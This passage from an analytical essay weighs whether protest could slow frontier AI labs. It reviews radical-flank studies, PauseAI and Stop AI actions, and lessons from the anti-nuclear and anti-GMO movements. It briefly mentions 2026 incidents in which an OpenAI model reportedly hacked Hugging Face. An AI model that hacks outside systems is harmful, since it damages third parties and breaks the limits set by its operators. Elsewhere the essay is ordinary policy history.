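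Donors in the experiment moved money from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one, because the threat helped both activists. Haines's donors had done the opposite, possibly because they cared more about keeping moderates in charge of the movement than about getting the most from each dollar.

The office supply company Staples behaved much as the model predicts. The Rainforest Action Network organised protests and a boycott over Staples' purchases from companies linked to deforestation in Indonesia. Staples then chose to work with the Environmental Defense Fund, a more moderate group (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023, *The Radical Flank Revisited*).

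Grandy and Hiatt's own study is unusual because it measures an outcome for businesses. They followed applications from 1987 to 2019 for licences to run American hydroelectric plants. Grandy and Hiatt count opponents' formal objections as moderate and their protests as radical. The combination of objections and protests was associated with a 90% longer wait for a licence, or about four extra years, where regulators had a lot of freedom to interpret the rules, and with a 33% shorter wait where they had little.

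The researchers argue that officials with more freedom try to satisfy the moderates before protesters damage their reputation, because they are easier to blame than officials who can point to the legislators who wrote the rules. The estimates depend on few cases, since both tactics occurred together in less than 2% of the yearly observations. Regulators eventually approved 94% of the licences, so opponents mostly won delays.

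These findings apply more easily to data centres than to models. Local officials often have wide discretion over whether to approve a building, and a noisy protest could make them take a resident's formal objection more seriously. No American regulator licenses training runs, so a lab's opponents have no comparable decision to delay. PauseAI's lawful marches would also count as radical by Grandy and Hiatt's definition.

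PauseAI's tactics are moderate, but its demand for a pause is not. If Stop AI became a serious threat to a lab's business, the lab could seek an agreement with an organisation that wanted outside testing or better protection for children, because meeting those demands would cost far less than a pause. The public might like PauseAI more when comparing it with Stop AI, but PauseAI could still get nothing from the lab. The agreement would not protect the lab from Stop AI, because neither measure would satisfy people who think companies should never build AGI.

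### Blockades and hunger strikes

Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's offices were disruptive and illegal but not violent. They led to arrests and a trial, which gave the group more publicity. In autumn 2025, someone from San Francisco's public defender's office walked on stage at an event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena, according to Transformer. In 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old San Francisco woman, was sentenced to 14 days in jail after a conviction connected with an AI protest. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) described her as the first person jailed for protesting against AI. The blockades do not appear to have changed any decision about training or releasing a model.

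The hunger strikes of September 2025 also targeted the labs directly, whereas climate activists have usually fasted to put pressure on governments. Michael Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office after a short PauseAI protest left him frustrated. He told Transformer that "you pressure them by getting some immediate attention" and by "actually being annoying". Pi and colleagues recorded that the strike outside Anthropic changed no policy.

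Hunger strikers are hard to place in the research on radical flanks because they show extreme commitment but endanger only themselves and don't stop anyone getting to work. The experiments tested tactics that harmed or threatened other people, so their results are a poor guide to how the public would react to a hunger strike. Trazzi later organised Stop the AI Race, a march in San Francisco in March 2026 with a milder demand, that chief executives commit to a pause if every other lab does the same.

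### Threats and violence

In November 2025, Stop AI said that a senior member had renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who tried to stop him buying weapons. The group denounced him and warned the authorities and AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. But Transformer reported that PauseAI had organised a protest with the same man the year before. This shows how hard it is for groups in a small movement to stay separate.

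On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had written about the risk of human extinction from AI and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. Within two days police arrested two other people over shots fired at the house, but they reportedly had no connection with the 20-year-old.

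PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Simpson and colleagues think such a clear separation should make it easier for moderates to benefit from the contrast with radicals. But the attacker seems to have shared PauseAI's central fear, so a critic could say that talk of extinction encourages violence. It is harder for a group to answer that charge than to expel a member who breaks its rules.

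Some AI safety organisations have been careful to avoid association with radical rhetoric. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement in 2025 but parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after recordings emerged in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

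Many people on social media posted comments approving of the attack on Altman's home. These comments don't measure public opinion, and people who joke about a crime may not support it. The technology journalist Brian Merchant thought the reaction had more to do with anger at unaccountable billionaires than with AI safety. OpenAI's critics could therefore disown the attacker and still argue that the company had done much to cause the hostility.

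Campaigners disagree about what follows from this. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would associate respectable safety organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters" and weaken their standing as experts. Transformer's article argues that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and points out that the climate movement grew very large without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

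PauseAI kept growing after the attack, but the surge in British sign-ups that September followed the AI hacking incidents, so it is weak evidence of the attack's effect. Violence would most likely lead the labs to tighten security and, as the British animal laboratories did, become more secretive.

### What moves people to act on AI

Researchers do not appear to have tested how a blockade by Stop AI would affect support for PauseAI. In the available experiments on AI campaigning, they have mostly varied the message rather than the tactics.

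*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children increased people's desire to act the most, and messages about human extinction increased it the least. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find very rapid change hard to imagine, and feel powerless when a story leaves nobody to rescue.

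Social Change Lab found a similar weakness in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but signing takes seconds, so the trial doesn't show how many would march or change their vote.

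The two studies disagree about jobs, and the issues that frighten people may also differ from the ones that make them act. Transformer reported that, in other research, Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

Campaigners who fear extinction don't have to stop talking about it. The entrepreneur's essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which stories about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms. The order of the arguments may matter more. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that one sequence appealed to American men and women, both liberal and conservative. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, and raised catastrophe last.

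The sequence ended with government testing, mandatory incident reports, an emergency off switch and stronger export controls. A lab could accept all of these and keep training more capable models, so a movement that adopted the most popular message might also ask for less than PauseAI wants.

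## What the anti-nuclear movements changed

In the 1970s, opponents of nuclear power in Western Europe and North America used much the same tactics: petitions, marches, lawsuits and occupations of building sites. Their results were very different. Denmark never built a nuclear power station, while France came to get about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Since the tactics varied so little, the governments and companies that the protesters faced must explain much of the difference.

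### Why similar movements had different results

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared four countries in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). A political opportunity structure is the set of lasting features of a political system that help or hinder outsiders who want to change policy. Kitschelt looked at how easily new demands reached parties, parliament and ministries, and how well the government could carry out the policies it chose.

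| Country | Access for new demands | Government's power to carry out policy | Average delay to nuclear plants by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Closed | Strong | 16 months |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 26 months |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 56 months |
| United States | Open | Weak | 86 months |

Delays were longest where the government was weak, whether or not it was open to new demands. But openness mattered in Sweden, where the Centre Party took up the opponents' cause and the issue helped bring down the Social Democratic government in 1976. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden finished the twelve reactors already planned, with little delay, and then stopped building.

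Opponents of nuclear power could challenge a plant's safety in court more easily in Germany than in France. From 1976, German law required a nuclear plant to have every precaution that current science and technology showed to be necessary, and judges had to decide what that meant. French judges could mostly check only whether officials had followed the right procedure. According to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, French opponents sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost almost every time.

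Local permits mattered too. Swedish municipalities could refuse a plant, and local opponents had stopped new sites by 1973, according to *Peoples' movements and protests*. French towns had no such veto, and French opponents got little help from the political parties, which argued more about who should own the nuclear industry than about whether to build it. In Denmark, Prime Minister Anker Jørgensen put the government's nuclear plans aside after seeing polls in August 1976 that showed strong opposition.

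State ownership protected the French programme from investors. The national utility, EDF, borrowed with the government's backing and built long series of similar reactors. Most large American utilities were private companies that had to satisfy lenders and the state commissions that set electricity prices. However, state ownership did not guarantee that a reactor would be built. Ireland's state-owned utility wanted one at Carnsore Point, but the government shelved the plan in 1980 after the main opposition party withdrew its support.

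Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, objects that Kitschelt's categories mix a country's formal institutions with the balance of power between its parties at the time. He rates West Germany's institutions as fairly open because its federal system and strong courts gave protesters several ways to challenge policy, though officials tended to treat them as enemies. If two specialists can classify the same country in opposite ways, the theory is better at explaining past results than at predicting new ones.

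Kriesi also argues that a weak state makes it easier to block a policy than to win a new one, because officials who cannot force through a power station may also be unable to impose an alternative.

### Divided leaders mattered more than large movements

Kolb tested these ideas on 18 rich democracies. For each country, he calculated the share of planned reactors that it had failed to build or abandoned before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. This is a better measure than a country's nuclear output. Switzerland got much more of its electricity from reactors than Canada did, but Swiss opponents had stopped a larger share of their government's planned reactors.

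The strength of a movement had no clear effect on its success. France's movement was one of the strongest and changed almost nothing, while moderate movements in Norway and the Netherlands achieved most of what they wanted. Success was most strongly linked to division among political leaders. Movements also did better where the public opposed nuclear power, and where they were trying to keep it out of countries that had not yet spent much on it. Open institutions helped only in countries that had already started building nuclear plants.

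These are correlations among a few countries, and several of the causes occurred together. Kolb's measure also counts reactors that a utility dropped because it no longer needed the electricity. Leaders may have become divided because nuclear power was already getting expensive.

### Wyhl

West Germany's best-known nuclear conflict began in Wyhl, a wine-growing village on the Rhine. Officials expected electricity demand to grow by 7% a year, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Mass occupation of proposed Wyhl nuclear power plant site in Germany, 1974-1977*. At that rate, demand would double in about ten years. The state's premier, Hans Filbinger, warned that without a nuclear plant at Wyhl, the lights would start to go out by the end of the decade.

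On 18 February 1975 about 300 local people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto the site and stopped the machines. They had protested against reactors along the Upper Rhine for four years and had just occupied the site of a lead factory across the river in France, according to Stephen Milder's article on the Environment & Society Portal. Police cleared the site, but several thousand people returned within days and held it for most of the year.

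Lawsuits then blocked construction. The state had ordered work to begin before the courts heard the objections, arguing that the region would otherwise run short of electricity. A court in Freiburg was not convinced and suspended the order in March 1975. In early 1976 the government promised not to build until the court cases were over, and the occupation ended. The Global Nonviolent Action Database reports that the court banned construction in March 1977 because of design faults.

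The opponents lost in court. A higher court overturned the ban in 1982, and the federal administrative court agreed in December 1985. But the protesters had delayed the plant long enough for the case for it to collapse. Demand grew much more slowly than forecast. In 1983 the next premier, Lothar Späth, said the state would not need the plant for another decade, and the utility abandoned it in the 1990s.

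Other groups found Wyhl hard to copy. Few places had such a well-established local alliance, and police were better prepared at later sites. Attempts to occupy Brokdorf and Grohnde turned into violent battles.

### Seabrook

Protesters at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, stopped one of two planned reactors. A small utility, the Public Service Company of New Hampshire, proposed the reactors in 1972 for about $1 billion and expected to finish the first in 1979. It received a construction permit in July 1976. Opponents founded the Clamshell Alliance that month, and police arrested 1,414 people during an occupation the following spring.

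Disputes over cooling water and electricity bills did more to stop work at Seabrook than the occupation that made the plant famous. Environmental groups objected to the tunnels that would carry warm water back to the sea, and regulators halted construction in 1977 and again in 1978 while they reconsidered the design. Customers objected to being charged for reactors that were not yet producing electricity. Hugh Gallen defeated New Hampshire's governor in 1978 largely over this charge, and the state banned it the next year, so the utility had to borrow more.

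The utility gave up the second reactor in 1984 and finished the first in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl. Massachusetts, whose border is near the plant, refused to help plan an evacuation, so the reactor could not get a licence to run at full power. The utility went bankrupt in January 1988. Federal regulators had already changed their rules to accept evacuation plans written by a utility, and the reactor began commercial operation in 1990.

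Seabrook's single completed reactor cost more than $6 billion. American prices had roughly tripled since 1972, so after inflation it cost about twice what the utility had expected to pay for two reactors. It is licensed to run until 2050, so the people who opposed it because they thought it was dangerous lost, although their campaign made other utilities more afraid of starting a reactor.

### How objections became costs

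Hearings and lawsuits could make a plant more expensive even if the opponents lost. According to Kitschelt, no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a nuclear licence by 1986. But officials who expected a lawsuit took longer over each permit. Kolb reports that German authorities tried to answer every conceivable safety objection in advance to make their decisions "court-proof".

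New safety rules also required builders to redesign plants already under construction. Research cited by Kolb found that the stricter standards of the 1970s doubled the materials and labour needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work. A German study estimated that nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements. That estimate does not isolate the cost of protest, because regulators would have tightened some rules anyway as they learned more about reactors.

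Meanwhile the utility had to pay interest. Suppose it has borrowed $3 billion for an almost finished plant, and a lawsuit keeps the plant closed for three years. Compound interest adds about $570 million to the bill at 6%, and about $1.2 billion at 12%. The same delay therefore cost utilities far more in the early 1980s, when American borrowing costs were about twice as high as a decade earlier.

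### Other causes of the decline

American nuclear power was in trouble before the large protests. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, the year before the first arrests at Seabrook. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered in the five years after 1973. The oil crisis had pushed up energy prices, and demand for electricity was growing less than half as fast as before. The mass occupations came too late to have caused the fall in orders, though early lawsuits and hearings may have discouraged some.

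Poor management also ruined projects. A group of public utilities in Washington State started building five reactors at once, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. At Diablo Canyon in California, engineers used the wrong drawings for some of the earthquake supports. Regulators suspended the plant's licence in 1981, weeks after police arrested some 1,900 people at a blockade there. The engineers' mistake did more to keep the reactor closed than the blockade did, though the blockade got more attention.

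Accidents then changed what the public and regulators would accept. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American regulators stopped issuing licences for about a year and ordered changes at existing plants. West Germany was already in a dispute over a nuclear waste plant at Gorleben when the accident happened. More than 50,000 people demonstrated, and the state premier said he could not proceed against such opposition, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990.

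After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. Britain and France kept theirs. Germany had a strong Green party, which had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, and the government faced an important state election two weeks after the accident. Charlie, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, guesses that protest made the German phase-out 10 to 30 percentage points more likely. This guess rests on a few hours' reading, but an accident plausibly has more effect where people have already organised.

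### Protest, public opinion and allies

In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) tried to measure how American protests affected policy between 1975 and 1995. He counted the anti-nuclear, environmental and peace protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times*, then checked whether policy changed after years with more protest. For nuclear power, he measured policy by the share of electricity that came from reactors and the number of construction permits.

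Anti-nuclear protest had no clear effect by itself, but it was followed by slower growth in nuclear power's share of electricity when the public was also turning against new plants. A typical increase in this combined pressure was associated with a fall in that growth of about half its usual year-to-year variation. There was no such link with construction permits. Environmental protests were associated with higher federal spending on the environment when politicians were also speaking up for the cause. Peace protests did not lead to cuts in military spending, with or without such support.

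The evidence for the anti-nuclear effect is weak. It rests on 16 yearly observations and would pass only a lenient statistical test. Giugni also could not control for interest rates or the demand for electricity. A gap of one year is short for an industry that takes a decade to build a plant. Even so, his results agree with Kolb's finding that a movement achieves little without support from voters or politicians.

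Giugni found no sign that more protest led to more public opposition a year later. He suggests that protesters may need an alarming event, such as an accident or an oil spill, before they can change many minds. His book *Social Protest and Policy Change*, which covers the United States, Italy and Switzerland, found combined effects only on issues that did not threaten the people in power too seriously.

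### Safer plants or fewer plants

Opponents got both, but the evidence for fewer plants is stronger. In 1973 the European Economic Community expected to have 160,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985, but by 1979 it had cut that forecast to 71,000. West German authorities issued no new construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982, partly because they had begun to require a workable plan for the waste. Slower growth in electricity demand explains some of the decline, but the waste requirement was a direct response to the conflict.

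Critics also made some reactors safer. In 1972 and 1973 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, used public hearings to question the systems that cool a reactor's core in an emergency. The hearings revealed doubts among the government's own experts, and regulators tightened the rules. The accident at Three Mile Island probably improved safety more than any protest did, because it showed operators how their training and control rooms could fail. It also led the industry to set up its own inspection body, whose members knew that one company's accident could ruin them all.

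Some of the cancelled plants never needed replacing. Wyhl is the clearest example, since the predicted electricity shortage never came. Elsewhere, coal often replaced nuclear power. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but voters rejected it in 1978 by 50.5% to 49.5%, and the country built a coal-fired power station nearby. Denmark relied mostly on coal until wind power grew.

A campaign against one danger can increase another. Coal also kills people, and when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, closed two nuclear plants for safety reasons in 1985, coal plants made up almost all the lost power. The economist Edson Severnini found that babies born in the most polluted areas afterwards weighed less. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's closures after Fukushima had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because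 fossil fuels replaced much of the nuclear power. A full comparison would also have to include the risk of a serious reactor accident.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign challenged a government weapons programme, which protesters could not stop by bankrupting a company. Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York. That November voters backed the freeze in eight of the nine states that voted on it, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution for it in May 1983. Later that month the House voted to fund development of the MX, a new nuclear missile.

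Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and supported a rival resolution that would have frozen weapons only after both sides had made deep cuts. But he also changed his language, saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Arms talks opened that June, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles.

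The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the peace movement with much of this change. Reagan's advisers worried that Congress and the European allies would stop supporting new missiles unless the president also seemed serious about peace. The political scientist Beth Fischer gives more weight to events in late 1983, when a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders and Reagan learned how close the two sides might have come to war. Others credit Reagan's long-standing horror of nuclear weapons, the American military build-up, or Gorbachev, who took power in 1985.

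The timing suggests that the movement had a limited effect. Reagan's tone softened while the campaign was growing, but the treaty came years after the campaign peaked, and it depended on a Soviet leader willing to make large concessions. Charlie guesses that protest made Reagan's turn towards arms control 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, and the later treaties only 5 to 15 points more likely.

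Giugni's finding on military spending does not settle the dispute, because a president can negotiate without cutting the budget. Giugni describes the freeze as a movement that politicians soon took over for their own purposes. Meyer (1993), in *Peace Protest and Policy*, points out that protest against American nuclear weapons rose and fell sharply over four decades while the policy stayed fairly stable.

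### What carries over to AI labs

Like a nuclear plant, a data centre needs a fixed site and local permission. But a reactor mainly endangers the people around it, so the farmers of Wyhl removed the danger they feared by stopping construction. A lab that loses a site, however, can train the same model elsewhere.

Seabrook took 18 years from proposal to operation, long enough for prices, governors and forecasts to change. A data centre often takes two or three years, so its opponents have less time to wait for the business case to fail. But AI chips lose their value much faster than a reactor does. If a company has bought $30 billion of chips that will stay competitive for five years, each year they spend in storage wastes about $6 billion, before interest.

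No one could have hidden the accident at Three Mile Island for long, because the plant was in a populated valley and the governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave. An AI model can fail inside the company that built it, and the public may learn of the failure only if the company or a victim reports it, as happened with the hacking incidents of 2026. AI protesters who need an accident to change people's minds therefore depend on disclosure rules more than the anti-nuclear movement did.

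The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is regulation. A utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to operate it, and a state commission decided what it could charge. Opponents could attend a hearing or challenge a ruling at each decision. American labs need no licence to train a model, and no commission sets their prices, so courts have far fewer approvals to suspend. A licensing law could change this even if its first standards were mild. Germany's 1976 law gave judges a reason to examine every reactor, though it banned none. Kriesi's argument suggests that such a law would be hard to win in the United States, where campaigners can block a construction project more easily than they can create a new system of control.

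Rivalry between countries also favours the labs. Denmark lost little by not building reactors when Sweden did, and could even buy Swedish electricity. American officials fear that a pause in AI would let China overtake the United States, which is closer to the problem the freeze campaign faced. Forsberg dealt with it by asking both sides to stop together, as PauseAI does with its proposed treaty. But satellites could count missile silos, and although they can also find a large data centre, they can't show what it is computing.

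## What the anti-GMO movement changed

Opponents of nuclear power relied mainly on permit challenges, lawsuits and delays. Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, found that they could also put pressure on shops. From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union approved no new GM crops for planting or import. American farmers kept planting GM crops, and by 2004 they were growing GM varieties on about 85% of the country's soybean land.

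### From the first shipments to the moratorium

British shoppers bought GM food willingly at first. In February 1996, Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling tins of purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cost less by weight than ordinary purée, and the two chains had sold about 1.8 million of them by 1999.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people who ate beef. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe. People learned to distrust officials who vouched for food, though BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. That autumn the first American shipments containing Monsanto's GM soybeans reached Europe, mixed with ordinary beans and unlabelled, and Greenpeace met the ships with protests. Soya was in so many processed foods that shoppers couldn't easily avoid it. More hostile coverage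 followed the news in February 1997 that scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

Charlie Harrison reports that opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain between 1996 and 1999.

A few governments acted before the shops did. In January 1997 the European Commission approved a GM maize although nearly all member states objected, and Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks. Friends of the Earth and other groups meanwhile leafleted supermarkets. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, promised in March 1998 to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. By the spring of 1999 the other big British chains had followed, along with the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé. Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer worked with the French chain Carrefour and others to find non-GM suppliers.

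In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. An approval needed 62 of the member states' 87 weighted votes, so 26 votes could block one, and these five countries had 30. The Commission could still have approved a crop if ministers deadlocked, as it had with the maize, but it chose not to. This created a de facto moratorium on new approvals, although no law banned GM crops.

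The labelling rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained about the moratorium to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that it had caused undue delay. The moratorium had ended by then, but European farmers still planted very few GM crops. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban farmers from growing GM crops even after the EU has approved them, and more than half have done so. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, most of it in Spain.

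The EU also imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year for animal feed. Most of it is GM, and meat and milk from animals fed on it need no GM label. The movement therefore changed what European farmers grew and shops sold more than what livestock ate.

### Why the supermarkets gave way

Monsanto had little reason to fear European shoppers, because it sold seeds to farmers. The sociologist Rachel Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that the structure of the industry was a primary reason for the movement's success. A few large supermarket chains controlled much of Europe's grocery trade and competed fiercely for the same customers. They also put their own names on many of the foods they sold, so a scare about an ingredient could damage the whole chain. This let campaigners hurt the supermarkets even though they could not hurt the seed companies directly.

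The supermarkets also gave up very little. Monsanto's soybeans helped farmers control weeds but offered shoppers no benefit they could taste or see, and Brazil could supply non-GM soybeans. Once one chain had advertised itself as GM-free, the others risked looking careless if they did not follow.

Frontier labs have no customer quite like a supermarket. The closest in size are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent labs much of their computing power and sell the labs' models to other businesses. But Europe's grocers had no money invested in Monsanto, while Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so a cloud company that dropped a lab it partly owns would damage its own investment.

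Banks, airlines and retailers that use AI to answer customers' questions are a closer match. The company saves money, as farmers did with their soybeans, while the customer may notice only a worse service. If enough customers wanted to speak to a person, one bank could advertise human staff, and its competitors might have to respond. But this would affect only one use of AI. The same bank could keep using a model to write software, where customers would never see it and the bank would lose much more by stopping. Many people also like using chatbots themselves, which was never true of herbicide-tolerant soybeans. A consumer campaign could therefore probably restrict some AI products, but it would struggle to make training models unprofitable.

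### Inside Germany's drug companies

Protest can also change a company's plans without a boycott. Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, studied how German protests against genetic engineering in the 1980s affected six pharmaceutical companies: Bayer, BASF, Hoechst, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim. They read company documents and 295 newspaper articles, and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists. Their study is the closest evidence on how protest influences a company's decisions about a new technology.

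The usual kinds of pressure on the companies were weak. Activists did not disrupt their operations, shareholders rejected the activists' proposals, and Germans showed no objection to genetically engineered medicines from abroad. Executives thought the activists were wrong and organised a campaign against them. A 1990 law permitted most of what the movement opposed.

The protests weakened biotechnology's supporters inside the companies. An executive who pushed for a controversial laboratory risked appearing to distract the company from the rest of its business. A former head of research recalled that some scientists would not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise it. Chemists whose skills biotechnology might make obsolete, and managers of chemical divisions who wanted its funding, could now also cite public hostility as a reason to oppose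 it.

Protest also made investments look riskier. Activists handed out objection forms to residents and sued over permits. In the state of Hesse, a Green environment minister blocked Hoechst's applications until a new government reversed the decision. Approval took a few months for a Boehringer Mannheim plant in conservative Bavaria, but four years or more for Hoechst in Frankfurt. One executive told Weber and colleagues that a year's delay cut the total return on a drug by 30%, while going 50% over its development budget cut the return by only 10%.

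Bayer, BASF and Hoechst could invest in their large chemical businesses instead of biotechnology. In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany, and its $37 million plant in Frankfurt stood idle. Bayer began production in Berkeley, California, the same year. Moving abroad caused problems because it separated researchers from the factories and from the executives who controlled the money. The three companies launched fewer biotechnology products in the 1990s than Schering, Boehringer Ingelheim and Boehringer Mannheim.

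The two Boehringers concentrated on medicines, so their leaders saw biotechnology as essential and mostly compared one biotechnology project with another. They also worked in places where the movement was weak, so it is hard to tell whether their focus or their location protected them. Schering provides a little evidence because it was in Berlin, a centre of the protests. It avoided biotechnology until new managers narrowed the company to pharmaceuticals from 1989, then bought two American biotechnology firms. But Schering can't settle the question, because it is only one company and had waited until the protests were past their peak.

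OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the Boehringers, since they have no other business to retreat to. Alphabet and Meta look more like Hoechst, because their executives could put the money for a training run into something else, although both companies now treat AI as vital to their main products. On this evidence, public hostility would slow a lab most if it made approvals unpredictable and if some of the company's leaders already wanted to spend less on AI. Data centre permits are already unpredictable in some American states.

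The effect could also outlast the protests. Bayer's chief executive called it "illusory" to expect the company to bring its biotechnology research back to Germany after the law became clearer.

### Three decisions at Monsanto

Monsanto made three well-known retreats, and protesters had the most direct influence on the first. In 1998 the seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make crops produce sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed each year. Monsanto was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land. Campaigners called the method "Terminator" and warned that it would ruin poor farmers who saved seed. Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for crop research in poor countries, urged Monsanto's board to give it up. In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised not to commercialise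 it.

Monsanto gave up little by promising not to sell sterile seeds. The technology was years from working in a commercial crop, and the company could already use patents and contracts to stop many farmers from saving its seeds. Even after buying Delta and Pine Land in 2007, it never sold sterile seeds. An AI lab could also give up little by promising not to release a product that it was not ready to sell.

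Buyers mattered most in the case of the GM potato. Monsanto's NewLeaf potato, on sale from 1995, produced a protein that killed the Colorado potato beetle. In 1999 and 2000 McCain, a large maker of frozen chips, and McDonald's turned against GM potatoes, and processors told farmers to stop planting them. A handful of companies bought so much of the crop that few farmers could ignore them. Monsanto withdrew the potato in 2001. It had never covered more than a few per cent of American potato land, partly because a new insecticide killed both the beetle and other pests. Protesters had made the buyers nervous, but a more widely grown potato might have been harder to drop.

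Foreign buyers then helped to stop Monsanto's GM wheat, which tolerated the company's weedkiller, Roundup. The United States exported about half its wheat, and buyers in Japan and Europe said they would not accept a GM variety. The Canadian Wheat Board, which sold most of western Canada's crop, reported that more than 80% of its customers wanted a guarantee of non-GM wheat. Many farmers opposed the GM wheat because they feared losing those sales. When Monsanto shelved it in May 2004, the company also pointed out that the area planted with spring wheat had fallen by almost a quarter since 1997. Protest in Europe and Japan had helped create the buyers' resistance, so the movement influenced Monsanto's decision indirectly. Argentina has since approved a different GM wheat, after Brazil agreed to import it.

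Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food* describes how other companies, some of them among the world's largest, cut their investment in agriculture in the late 1990s, concentrated on a few crops or sold their farm divisions. Crop prices were also low in those years, which made farming a less attractive business regardless of the protests. Monsanto kept selling GM maize, soya and cotton in the Americas.

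### Harrison's estimates

Harrison studied the anti-GM protests to find out whether protests against AI could help bring about an American pause in its development. The study took 70 to 80 hours and included a survey of six historians. Harrison estimates that protest made Europe's moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. The table shows some of the estimates for other decisions, each based on a few hours' reading.

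| Decision | Increase in likelihood due to protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
| End of Harvard's balloon experiment | 30–60 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build a nuclear bomb | 1–15 |
| Tighter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

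These are judgements, not calculations. Harrison also chose cases in which protest might have mattered and left out the many technologies that spread despite opposition, so the table does not show how often protest works.

The GM case encouraged Harrison in some ways. Harrison found no demonstrations in the tens of thousands during the late 1990s campaigns, but small, inventive protests still got a lot of coverage. The events that turned the public against GM food, such as BSE, did not involve harm from GM crops. Harrison advised AI campaigners to look for allies such as artists, and to emphasise injustice rather than the probability of extinction, because reasoned arguments about risk do not mobilise the public. But GM opponents had sympathetic Green parties in the French and German governments, while no party in power supported an AI pause. Harrison concluded that a pause would be hard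 to win in the short run.

Europe's divided system also helped the movement, because a few strict governments could hold up approvals for everyone. Harrison doubted that American states would push one another towards stricter AI rules. New York and Illinois have since followed California in passing frontier AI laws, which counts somewhat against that prediction.

One reader objected that no company in these cases could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that politicians did not see the technologies as vital to national competition. Harrison replied that a 2010 German law to keep reactors open had been worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. But another part of the optimistic case is weaker now than it was in 2023. Harrison thought then that the biotechnology industry had lobbied harder than AI companies, citing the more than $140 million it spent in the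 United States between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised almost as much in the second half of 2025 alone.

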